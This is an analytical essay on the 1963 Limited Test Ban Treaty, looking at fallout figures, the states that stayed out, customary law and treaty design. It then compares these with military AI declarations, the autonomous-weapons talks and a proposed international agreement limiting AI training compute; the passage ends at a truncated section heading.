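The yields come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2000) by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). UNSCEAR's counts below leave out 39 safety trials, and it lists 22 Chinese tests rather than the usual 23.

| State | Atmospheric tests | Total yield (megatons) | Fission yield behind worldwide fallout (megatons) |
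|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 219 | 247.3 | 85.1 |
| United States | 197 | 153.8 | 53.2 |
| China | 22 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| France | 45 | 10.2 | 5.9 |
| Britain | 21 | 8.1 | 4.2 |

The share of the two outsiders is

$$\frac{20.7 + 10.2}{440} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percent. A single Soviet bomb, the 50-megaton device of October 1961, released more energy than all the French and Chinese atmospheric tests together.

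France and China's share of the fallout was somewhat larger. Strontium-90 and most other long-lived fallout come from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, not from fusion. UNSCEAR estimates that the two countries produced about 11 percent of the fission debris that spread around the world. The largest Soviet bombs got most of their energy from fusion, and much of the debris from American tests on Pacific atolls fell nearby.

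After 1963 the picture is completely different. UNSCEAR lists 63 atmospheric tests from 1964 to 1980, of which France conducted 41 and China 22.

States outside the treaty accounted for 7 percent of the total yield of atmospheric tests, but 100 percent of the yield after 1963. The first figure suggests that the states that mattered most had joined, and the second that the treaty failed to stop anyone who still wanted to test in the air. Neither is a good measure of how much the outsiders' absence mattered. The 7 percent is low mainly because the three original parties had exploded 409 megatons before they signed. The outsiders' share after 1963 would have been 100 percent even if France had exploded one small bomb and China none, because no member declared an atmospheric test.

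The treaty probably prevented more fallout than the outsiders' tests produced, unless the superpowers would have nearly stopped testing in the atmosphere without it. From 1951 to 1962, atmospheric tests averaged 34 megatons a year, even with the moratorium. At that rate, the world would have matched the outsiders' 31 megatons in eleven months. The superpowers might well have slowed down anyway, since they already had very large bombs that worked, but even at a tenth of their earlier rate they would have exploded 31 megatons in about nine years.

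### How fast the fallout declined

A worldwide network measured how much strontium-90 reached the ground each year. The figures are in petabecquerels. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion of them.)

| Year | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 38.9 | 6.8 |
| 1960 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| 1963 | 97.0 | 11.4 |
| 1964 | 61.3 | 15.6 |
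| 1967 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 1971 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1973 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Fallout in the northern hemisphere fell by 94 percent between 1963 and 1967. The treaty was only partly responsible, because the superpowers had conducted their last atmospheric tests in late 1962, before they agreed on it. But the treaty made this halt last. Fallout had also dropped sharply in 1960, during an earlier moratorium, then rose to a record after testing resumed.

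The decline stopped between 1967 and 1971, when France and China were testing their first hydrogen bombs. In the southern hemisphere, where France tested, the amount rose. The French and Chinese tests therefore had a measurable effect, but it was small compared with the 1963 peak.

Carbon-14 declined more slowly. Nuclear explosions create this radioactive form of carbon when their neutrons strike nitrogen in the air, and by the time the treaty took effect, its level in the northern atmosphere had almost doubled. About half of the excess was gone within roughly a decade. The oceans and plants absorbed it, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, diluted the rest. Radioactive decay contributed almost nothing, since carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years. The decline is good evidence that large atmospheric tests had stopped, but its speed mostly reflects how carbon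 moves through nature.

UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 by the 1990s. Even the peak was less than a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. Doses near the test sites, including those in French Polynesia, were much larger than these averages.

### The flash of September 1979

There may have been one more atmospheric test, possibly conducted by a member of the treaty. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, launched to watch for violations of the 1963 treaty, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball.

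A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors disagreed in a way they had not during known tests, and the panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose fragments that reflected sunlight. Aircraft found no radioactive debris. Other government scientists thought that underwater sound recordings pointed to an explosion. In 2018, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that these recordings, together with traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, supported the case for a nuclear test. The combined evidence makes a small test likely but does not prove one.

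If the 1979 flash was a nuclear test, the main suspect is Israel, perhaps with South African help. Both countries belonged to the treaty, so a test by either would have clearly violated it. UNSCEAR lists no test for 1979, and the United States never formally accused anyone. If the flash was a test, the treaty's lack of a verification body and a complaints procedure did more harm in this case than any state's absence from the treaty.

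### Complaints, new nuclear states and continued testing

France's nonmembership made it harder to complain about its tests. Australia and New Zealand had to rely on general international law at the International Court of Justice, although a breach of the treaty would have been much simpler to argue. One judge noted in a separate opinion, published with the judgment (ICJ 1974), that Australia's request for an order to stop the tests rested on 22 lines of legal argument.

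But French membership would not have given the court jurisdiction, because the treaty does not refer disputes to any court. Membership would have made little difference to underground tests, since the superpowers mostly tolerated even radioactive leaks that crossed borders.

The treaty also failed to stop new states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but nonmembership explains very little of that failure. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk. Of the new states, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973, though India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them later. Only China and North Korea, of these six, were outside the 1963 treaty.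 India and Pakistan tested underground, which the treaty allowed, and South Africa built six warheads without a declared test.

Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states to the superpowers' promises to protect allies that gave up the bomb, exporters' restrictions on sales of nuclear technology, and a growing view among governments that nuclear weapons are unacceptable. If he is right, the test ban prevented little proliferation, and little of the proliferation that occurred resulted from states staying outside the treaty.

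Outsiders could also have given members a reason to keep testing. The three original parties carried out roughly 1,200 underground tests after signing, mainly because the two superpowers were competing with each other. China's weapons played some part. In 1967 the Johnson administration justified a new missile defense system as protection against a small Chinese attack, and the 1971 Cannikin test tried out the warhead for one of its interceptors. But the United States was reacting to China's missiles and bombs, which China could also have developed as a treaty member, although more slowly.

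No member openly went back to atmospheric testing or left the treaty in the sixteen years between China's first atmospheric test and its last, which suggests that French and Chinese tests did not seriously threaten it. The fear in 1963 that a French bomb would give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave turned out to be wrong.

### Why France and China left the atmosphere

Nonmembership arguably did not matter much, because the states outside the treaty came to follow its ban on atmospheric tests anyway. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, and North Korea has never tested there. Horschig (2025), a political scientist who studies nuclear norms, describes a strong international norm against all explosive nuclear tests and notes that only North Korea has conducted one this century. Lederer reports fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000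 since 1945.

The dates suggest a less flattering explanation for France and China.

| State | First full hydrogen bomb | Last declared atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | November 1962 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | December 1962 |
| Britain | November 1957 | September 1958 |
| China | June 1967 | October 1980 |
| France | August 1968 | September 1974 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which joined the treaty, and France and China, which did not, all stopped testing in the atmosphere only after they had a working hydrogen bomb. Because these bombs are so hard to test underground, a state that already has one gives up much less by moving its tests there.

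Technical maturity does not explain exactly when each country stopped testing in the air. China continued for thirteen years after its first hydrogen bomb, and France for six. Protest probably accounts for some of the difference. In 1973 New Zealand sent a navy frigate to the waters off Moruroa, and Australian unions boycotted French goods and transport. France was much more exposed to this kind of pressure than China, which had few ties with the countries under its fallout.

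Litigation probably mattered less. France kept testing in the atmosphere despite the International Court of Justice's interim order. It announced its move underground the month before the court's hearings in July 1974, so the case may have affected the timing, but French engineers must have begun preparing the shafts earlier. China also stopped atmospheric testing, though nobody sued it. Cost cannot explain either country's move, because underground tests were more expensive, but it helps explain why both kept testing in the atmosphere as long as they did.

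North Korea is better evidence for the norm against atmospheric testing. When it began testing in 2006, it had no hydrogen bomb and had never promised not to test in the atmosphere. Nobody had openly done so for 26 years, and a North Korean atmospheric test would have caused far more alarm than an underground one, especially in China and Japan. But North Korea also had a suitable mountain, small bombs, and good reason to hide the debris that would reveal their design. It would have had to choose between the norm and its weapons program only if it had needed to test a bomb too large for its tunnels.

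France's last test series is also consistent with the norm against atmospheric testing. When Chirac resumed testing in 1995 despite worldwide protests, he kept the explosions underground. By then, however, France was legally committed not to test in the atmosphere and had no technical reason to do so.

### Is a ban on atmospheric tests now customary law?

A ban on atmospheric tests under customary international law would bind even France, China and North Korea, which never joined the treaty, but such a ban exists only if states avoid these tests because they believe the law requires it.

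In 1974 the evidence for a customary rule against atmospheric testing was weak. The International Court of Justice avoided the question, but one of its judges addressed it in *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén* (Petrén, 1974). Petrén agreed that Australia's claim was without object, though for different reasons from the majority's. He saw no proof that enough states capable of building nuclear weapons avoided atmospheric tests because they thought the law forbade them. He considered China's recent atmospheric test of a powerful bomb enough to refute the existence of such a rule. Each atmospheric test by a state outside the treaty therefore spread fallout and also weakened the case for the only general rule that could have bound that state.

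The case for a customary ban is much stronger now. No state has openly tested in the atmosphere since 1980, and both France and China have publicly renounced such tests. There are still three serious objections:

- **Members may simply be obeying the treaty.** Their restraint then says little about custom. Green, in *India and a Customary Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban*, quotes a judge who saw the same problem with the UN Charter: when almost every state belongs, there is very little outside practice to examine. The behavior of France, China and North Korea therefore counts for more, and none of them has clearly said that customary law was its reason for staying out of the atmosphere.
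- **Some states' practice may carry more weight.** The court looks especially at states whose interests a rule particularly affects, and nuclear-armed states have argued that this means them. Spagnolo (2022), in *International Legal Obligations Related to Nuclear Disarmament and Nuclear Testing*, points out that in 2016 the court recognized the Marshall Islands' special reasons for concern about nuclear disarmament. Victims of testing may therefore count as well. For atmospheric tests the choice hardly matters, because both groups now refrain from them.
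- **A state can exempt itself by objecting.** It has to object persistently while the rule is forming. France and China might once have qualified, but both gave up the practice they had defended. North Korea's threat in 2017 to explode a bomb over the Pacific came decades after everyone else had stopped.

Green cautiously accepts that even a ban on all nuclear tests is probably customary law, although India is exempt because it has long objected. That conclusion is open to doubt for underground tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea, a third of the nuclear-armed states, have conducted them since 1996, and the United States and China have not ratified the CTBT. The ban on atmospheric tests does not have these problems and is probably customary law today, though no court has ruled that it is. Green notes that some writers call it a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state can exempt itself,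 but this is harder to show.

Another argument rests on general environmental law, under which states have a customary duty to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other countries. An atmospheric test whose fallout caused such damage would breach that duty even without a specific rule on testing. Spagnolo also takes the court's 1973 interim order as confirmation that nuclear tests violate the sovereignty of affected states. This reads too much into the order, because an interim order protects rights a state may have without deciding whether it has them.

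A customary ban would also bind the treaty's members even after they withdrew, which any of them can do on three months' notice. If the United States or Russia left the treaty, for example, it would still have no legal right to test in the atmosphere.

### Why three members were enough

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why states join treaties that protect shared resources such as clean air or the ozone layer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he uses game theory to examine which treaties can last when no world government can force states to join.

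A simple version of his model has a number of identical states. If one of them stops polluting, it pays a cost $c$, and every state, including itself, gains a benefit $b$. Suppose that $b$ is smaller than $c$, so no state would stop on its own. If $k$ states agree to stop together, each gains

$$kb - c$$

The agreement is worthwhile for its members once $k$ is at least $c/b$. It is stable when $k$ is the smallest whole number that meets this condition, because if one member left, the others would no longer gain by continuing and the agreement would collapse. A larger group is not stable, since any member could leave, save $c$ and lose only $b$.

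If $c$ is 2.5 times $b$, for example, three members are enough. Each member then has a net gain of half of $b$, while each outsider gains three times $b$ because it does not bear $c$. Outsiders therefore have no reason to join.

The model fits the 1963 treaty in some ways. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the original parties gave up relatively little by ending atmospheric ones, and three states could make an agreement worthwhile by themselves. A ban on all tests requires each member to give up more, so under the model it would probably need more members. In 1996, some governments did insist that more states be bound, which led to the rule requiring 44 ratifications.

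The two superpowers had produced more than nine-tenths of the atmospheric yield, so their membership mattered much more than anyone else's. France and China did not yet have hydrogen bombs, so they would have given up more by joining. A model that considers only clean air leaves out the original parties' military reasons for signing, which included the hope of slowing China's program.

### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

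The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from nonmembers, starting a year after the protocol took effect in January 1989. They later had to stop exporting the chemicals to nonmembers, and the restrictions also covered products containing them, such as refrigerators. A nonmember could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

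These limits reverse the incentives in Barrett's simple model, where an outsider gains each time another state joins. Each state that joined the Montreal Protocol shrank the market left for outsiders. The protocol also avoided the extremes of the two test ban treaties. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from states accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so a large group had to join but no single small state could block it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

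It is hard to say how much of this success came from the threat of trade restrictions. Industry was developing substitutes, and poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay these countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests the money mattered at least as much as the threat.

The negotiators of 1963 could not easily have copied this approach because there was no open market in nuclear weapons to close. The nearest equivalent in the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) is the clause that forbids members to take part in anyone's atmospheric tests, but France and China could conduct theirs without help. Stronger penalties would have had to target unrelated trade. France belonged to NATO and the European Common Market, whose other members would hardly have punished it for testing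 bombs. The United States had banned almost all trade with China since 1950, so it had little trade left to restrict.

Payment did not work either, since de Gaulle turned down Kennedy's offer of nuclear help.

### Late entry to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France and China also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, while China attacked the treaty as discriminatory. Asterisk lists both among the important states that stayed out, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and describes the treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier". Membership still grew from 46 to 91 by 1975.

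China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, and France joined that August. The treaty recognizes any state that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so both could join without giving up their weapons or their underground tests.

Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave France and China recognition as nuclear powers and required them to give up little. By then, joining the 1963 treaty would also have required little of them, because both had already stopped testing in the atmosphere. But it offered no comparable benefit, and neither joined.

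## Military AI declarations and the powers that did not sign

No treaty deals specifically with the military use of AI. Governments have issued non-binding declarations and spent more than a decade discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The main military powers have joined some of these efforts and refused others. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition kept a UN conference in Geneva from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

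### The summits from The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea organized the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. A government could endorse the Call to Action published there (REAIM, 2023) without changing anything its military was doing. The document invites states to write national strategies, share good practices and make sure that humans remain responsible for decisions. It also warns that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI without enough testing.

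Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. TechSpot reports that the hosts had not invited Russia and that Israel attended but did not sign. China signed, though it recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

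The Blueprint for Action that REAIM (2024) published after its second summit, held in Seoul that September, goes somewhat further. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing and measures to keep AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. It also says humans must keep control of all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 61 states supported it. China, India and Israel attended without endorsing it, and the hosts again left out Russia, this time explicitly because of its invasion of Ukraine.

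The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests two reasons for China's refusal. China may not have wanted to slow its military adoption of AI while competing with the United States, and it prefers UN-led frameworks to those it sees as Western-dominated. Both reasons are outside observers' inferences. The nuclear clause was probably not the main obstacle, because two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

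The A Coruña text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. It asks states to:

- assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before using it
- test each system for the particular uses it is meant for
- keep audit trails and report incidents
- train the people who operate AI systems and the commanders above them
- name an official to coordinate the responsible use of AI

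The wording is still soft. States should "consider" risk assessments and share information "where consistent with national security". The text also has no clause on nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That doesn't fully explain the omission, since the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed the Seoul clause. They may have accepted it only because it was not binding. By now, an expert commission set up by the first summit was recommending a legally binding agreement on the subject.

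| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 60 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The later figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on that list.

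### Why support fell in 2026

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

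None of this is an official American or Chinese explanation, but the American refusal fits the Pentagon's AI strategy of the month before. According to Defense One (2026), that strategy did not mention the ethical use of AI and expressed suspicion of the idea of AI responsibility. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both powers sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. They think countries unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

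China stayed out of the military AI declaration in 2024, when 61 other states signed. In 2026 the United States stayed out too, and 26 fewer states signed on the day. Some states may have followed Washington, but the drop may also reflect the more detailed text, so it is impossible to say how many did.

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States had once led this kind of diplomacy. At the summit in The Hague it presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through its ten measures in a paper of the same title. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. Under the measures, for example, senior officials should oversee AI with high-consequence uses, and militaries should be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states say that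 they "will" implement the measures and publish appropriate information about how they do so, which is firmer than anything in the summit texts.

Forty-five countries had joined the U.S.-launched pledge by mid-November 2023, and almost 60 by October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). China and Russia did not join. Israel did, though it had refused to endorse either summit text. So a country's refusal may depend as much on who offers a text as on its content.

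### What a refusal means

A state that stays out of a treaty, as France did in 1963, keeps a legal freedom that the treaty's members give up. Refusing to endorse a military AI declaration preserves no such freedom, because endorsers give none up. As Steene and Jenks explain, the American declaration neither adds to nor changes any state's obligations under international law. The laws of war apply to endorsers and non-endorsers alike.

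Endorsing a declaration also does not create the interim duty that comes with signing a treaty. There is nothing to ratify, and a government can drop its support without notice.

Endorsing a declaration is so easy that refusing is a fairly strong political signal. It suggests that a government objects to the principles, to the other endorsers or to the expectation that it will follow the text. But refusal is a poor guide to what the country's military does. In 2023 the Pentagon already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, without needing a declaration. Endorsers may also do very little. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, cites an assessment that found average compliance of just 53 percent with the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House.

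### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no country can block its resolutions, but they are only recommendations. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States joined the opponents, three months before it declined to endorse the A Coruña text.

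Another 2025 resolution dealt with the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These votes show that many governments want rules, but the states with the most relevant weapons often do not.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, have discussed autonomous weapons under it for more than a decade. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting the negotiations.

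The conference ended on November 21 with a weaker result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the parties will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

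The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The major powers had more influence here than France or China had over the 1963 treaty, because they were parties to the convention, which works by consensus and so lets any party block a decision. A new protocol would bind only the states that separately agreed to it, so the United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Instead, they withheld consensus and kept the other parties from negotiating a treaty in this forum, much as India blocked the CTBT in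 Geneva in 1996.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of military AI. On February 28, 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, most of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform. The data still classified the school as part of a military compound. Since people were relying on the system's information rather than leaving the attack to a machine, a treaty on autonomous weapons probably would not have applied. The A Coruña text covers such systems and says they should support human judgment without replacing it. The United States had declined to endorse it 23 days before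 the strike, although an endorsement would not have obliged anyone to check the data.

### The gap between signing and ratifying

If governments agree on a treaty, some will probably sign it but never ratify it. Researchers at a two-day workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026 looked for the reasons in a database of 128 arms control agreements. For each agreement, Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the number of signatories that had not ratified it and their share of the total. The missing ratifications were concentrated in a handful of agreements, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapon sales, had the most, with 33.

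The researchers then tested whether a treaty's design was related to its gap. They looked at whether it had two parties or many, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and how intrusive its verification was, measured by the number of verification mechanisms. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Treaties with more verification tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

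This is some evidence against the idea that strict inspections discourage states from ratifying. The researchers think domestic politics matters more, and point to the two-thirds majority the US Senate requires. But they base this on earlier research and individual cases, since their own data do not measure domestic politics.

There are also problems with the data. The database's figures differ from the UN's current records, as the researchers acknowledge:

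| Treaty | Gap in the database | Gap from the UN figures they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | 25% | 25 of 143 signatories, or 17% |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 28% | 21 of 95 signatories, or 22% |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is listed with a gap of 100 percent, although its negotiators deliberately made it a political agreement that did not need ratification. Counting verification mechanisms is also a crude way to measure how intrusive they are, since one surprise inspection may be harder to accept than several data exchanges.

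A larger problem is that the measure leaves out states that never sign, so France, China and North Korea add nothing to the gap for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. If strict verification deters states, some may refuse to sign, or negotiators may weaken the text beforehand, and neither would show up as a missing ratification. The measure also counts every state equally, so the CTBT's gap is under 5 percent even though it includes the United States, China and Russia.

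### Going ahead without the main military powers

Wan and colleagues, who also used the Uppsala database, argue that countries wanting a treaty on autonomous weapons should stop waiting for consensus. Their model is the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Some of these fail to explode at first and later kill civilians, often children who mistake them for toys.

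In 2007, governments frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. The participants committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The convention has clearly changed its members' behavior. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has also damaged the reputation of states that still use these weapons. They do not measure this effect, but there are signs of it. When the United States decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, it had to defend the decision publicly, and allies such as Britain, Canada and Spain distanced themselves from it.

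The war in Ukraine is also the best argument against the Oslo model. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. Neither had joined the convention, so neither broke it, and the damage to their reputations did not stop them. Lithuania, which fears a Russian attack, left the convention in March 2025. A member that expects to fight a state outside the convention may decide that it needs a weapon its enemy will use.

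The comparison with 1963 is least encouraging on participation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty included from the start the two countries that had tested most, but an Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons would lack the countries most likely to build them in large numbers. Those countries' continued use of the weapons would also make it hard to argue that a ban had become customary law, as French and Chinese tests did for the test ban in the 1970s.

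Concern for their reputation may do less to deter states from using autonomous weapons than from using cluster munitions. An unexploded bomblet is physical evidence that investigators can photograph. But the same drone may attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software, and outsiders may be unable to tell which happened.

Still, waiting for the major powers has drawbacks, since the CCW talks may take two more years to produce a text that isn't binding. A treaty among willing states would bind at least those states, and could forbid them to help outsiders use the banned weapons. The stronger objection to such a treaty is that strict terms could leave its members worse defended, which will worry Ukraine's neighbors much more than a country like New Zealand.

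Continuing the summits without the major powers is easier to justify, because the summit declarations do not require anyone to give up a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers that started REAIM to keep it going and use it to share working methods, especially with countries that have little experience of military AI. A country that learns how to test a targeting system properly benefits even if China and the United States ignore the declaration.

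## How proposed limits on AI would deal with states that stay out

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, nor do the declarations on military AI. Researchers have proposed such limits, and their proposals would put far more pressure on states that stay out than the Limited Test Ban Treaty did. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft agreement that would deny AI chips to nonmembers and, as a last resort, let members destroy nonmembers' data centers. In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the United States threaten to hold back China's AI development to secure a deal that would slow development in both countries. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel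 for AI incidents, but they set no limits.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement to halt progress, possibly for decades, toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence could cause human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

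The main limits are on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

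Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low as a precaution, because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical cap, but that limit let most weapons development continue, whereas they want theirs to stop AI from becoming more capable.

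To enforce the limits, members would have to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, open to inspectors, within 120 days. The cutoff is the computing power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Together these cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Members would also ban research into more efficient training methods.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and together they could amend the agreement for everyone. Members could request up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, far more than the three or seven the superpowers argued about in the early 1960s. But each inspection would need the whole council's consent, so the United States and China could each block inspections on its own territory. They would have to rely on their intelligence services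 and routine monitoring of declared sites to check on each other.

### What nonmembers would face

The 1963 treaty asks members only not to help an outsider with a forbidden test. Under MIRI's draft, members would work actively against outsiders' AI projects:

- They would normally refuse to sell nonmembers AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips.
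- They would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop nonmembers from developing superintelligence. The draft encourages them to gather intelligence on nonmembers but does not require it.
- If sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council failed, a member could sabotage a nonmember's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centers. In an emergency it could skip the earlier steps.
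- A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The others could then act against it as they could against any nonmember.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no existing model comes close to. But members must assume that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, which broadens the grounds for using force. A nonmember that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would therefore give members a reason to act against it, although any action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

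The legal basis for such an attack is weak. Members could agree not to treat it as aggression, but the country they attacked would not be a party to that agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that training an AI model is an armed attack.

The Security Council could provide a better legal basis, as it did when it ordered North Korea to stop nuclear testing. But Britain, France and Russia could each veto such an order against themselves.

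Chip sales are a more practical source of pressure. A country that joined could keep buying AI chips and using them under supervision, while one that stayed out would lose its supply. The Montreal Protocol similarly closed members' markets to outsiders, but the negotiators of 1963 had nothing comparable to withhold. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

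The most damaging outsider might be a country without a leading AI model. If the Netherlands or Taiwan stayed out and freely sold chipmaking equipment or chips, the restrictions would fail. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Threatening China with throttling

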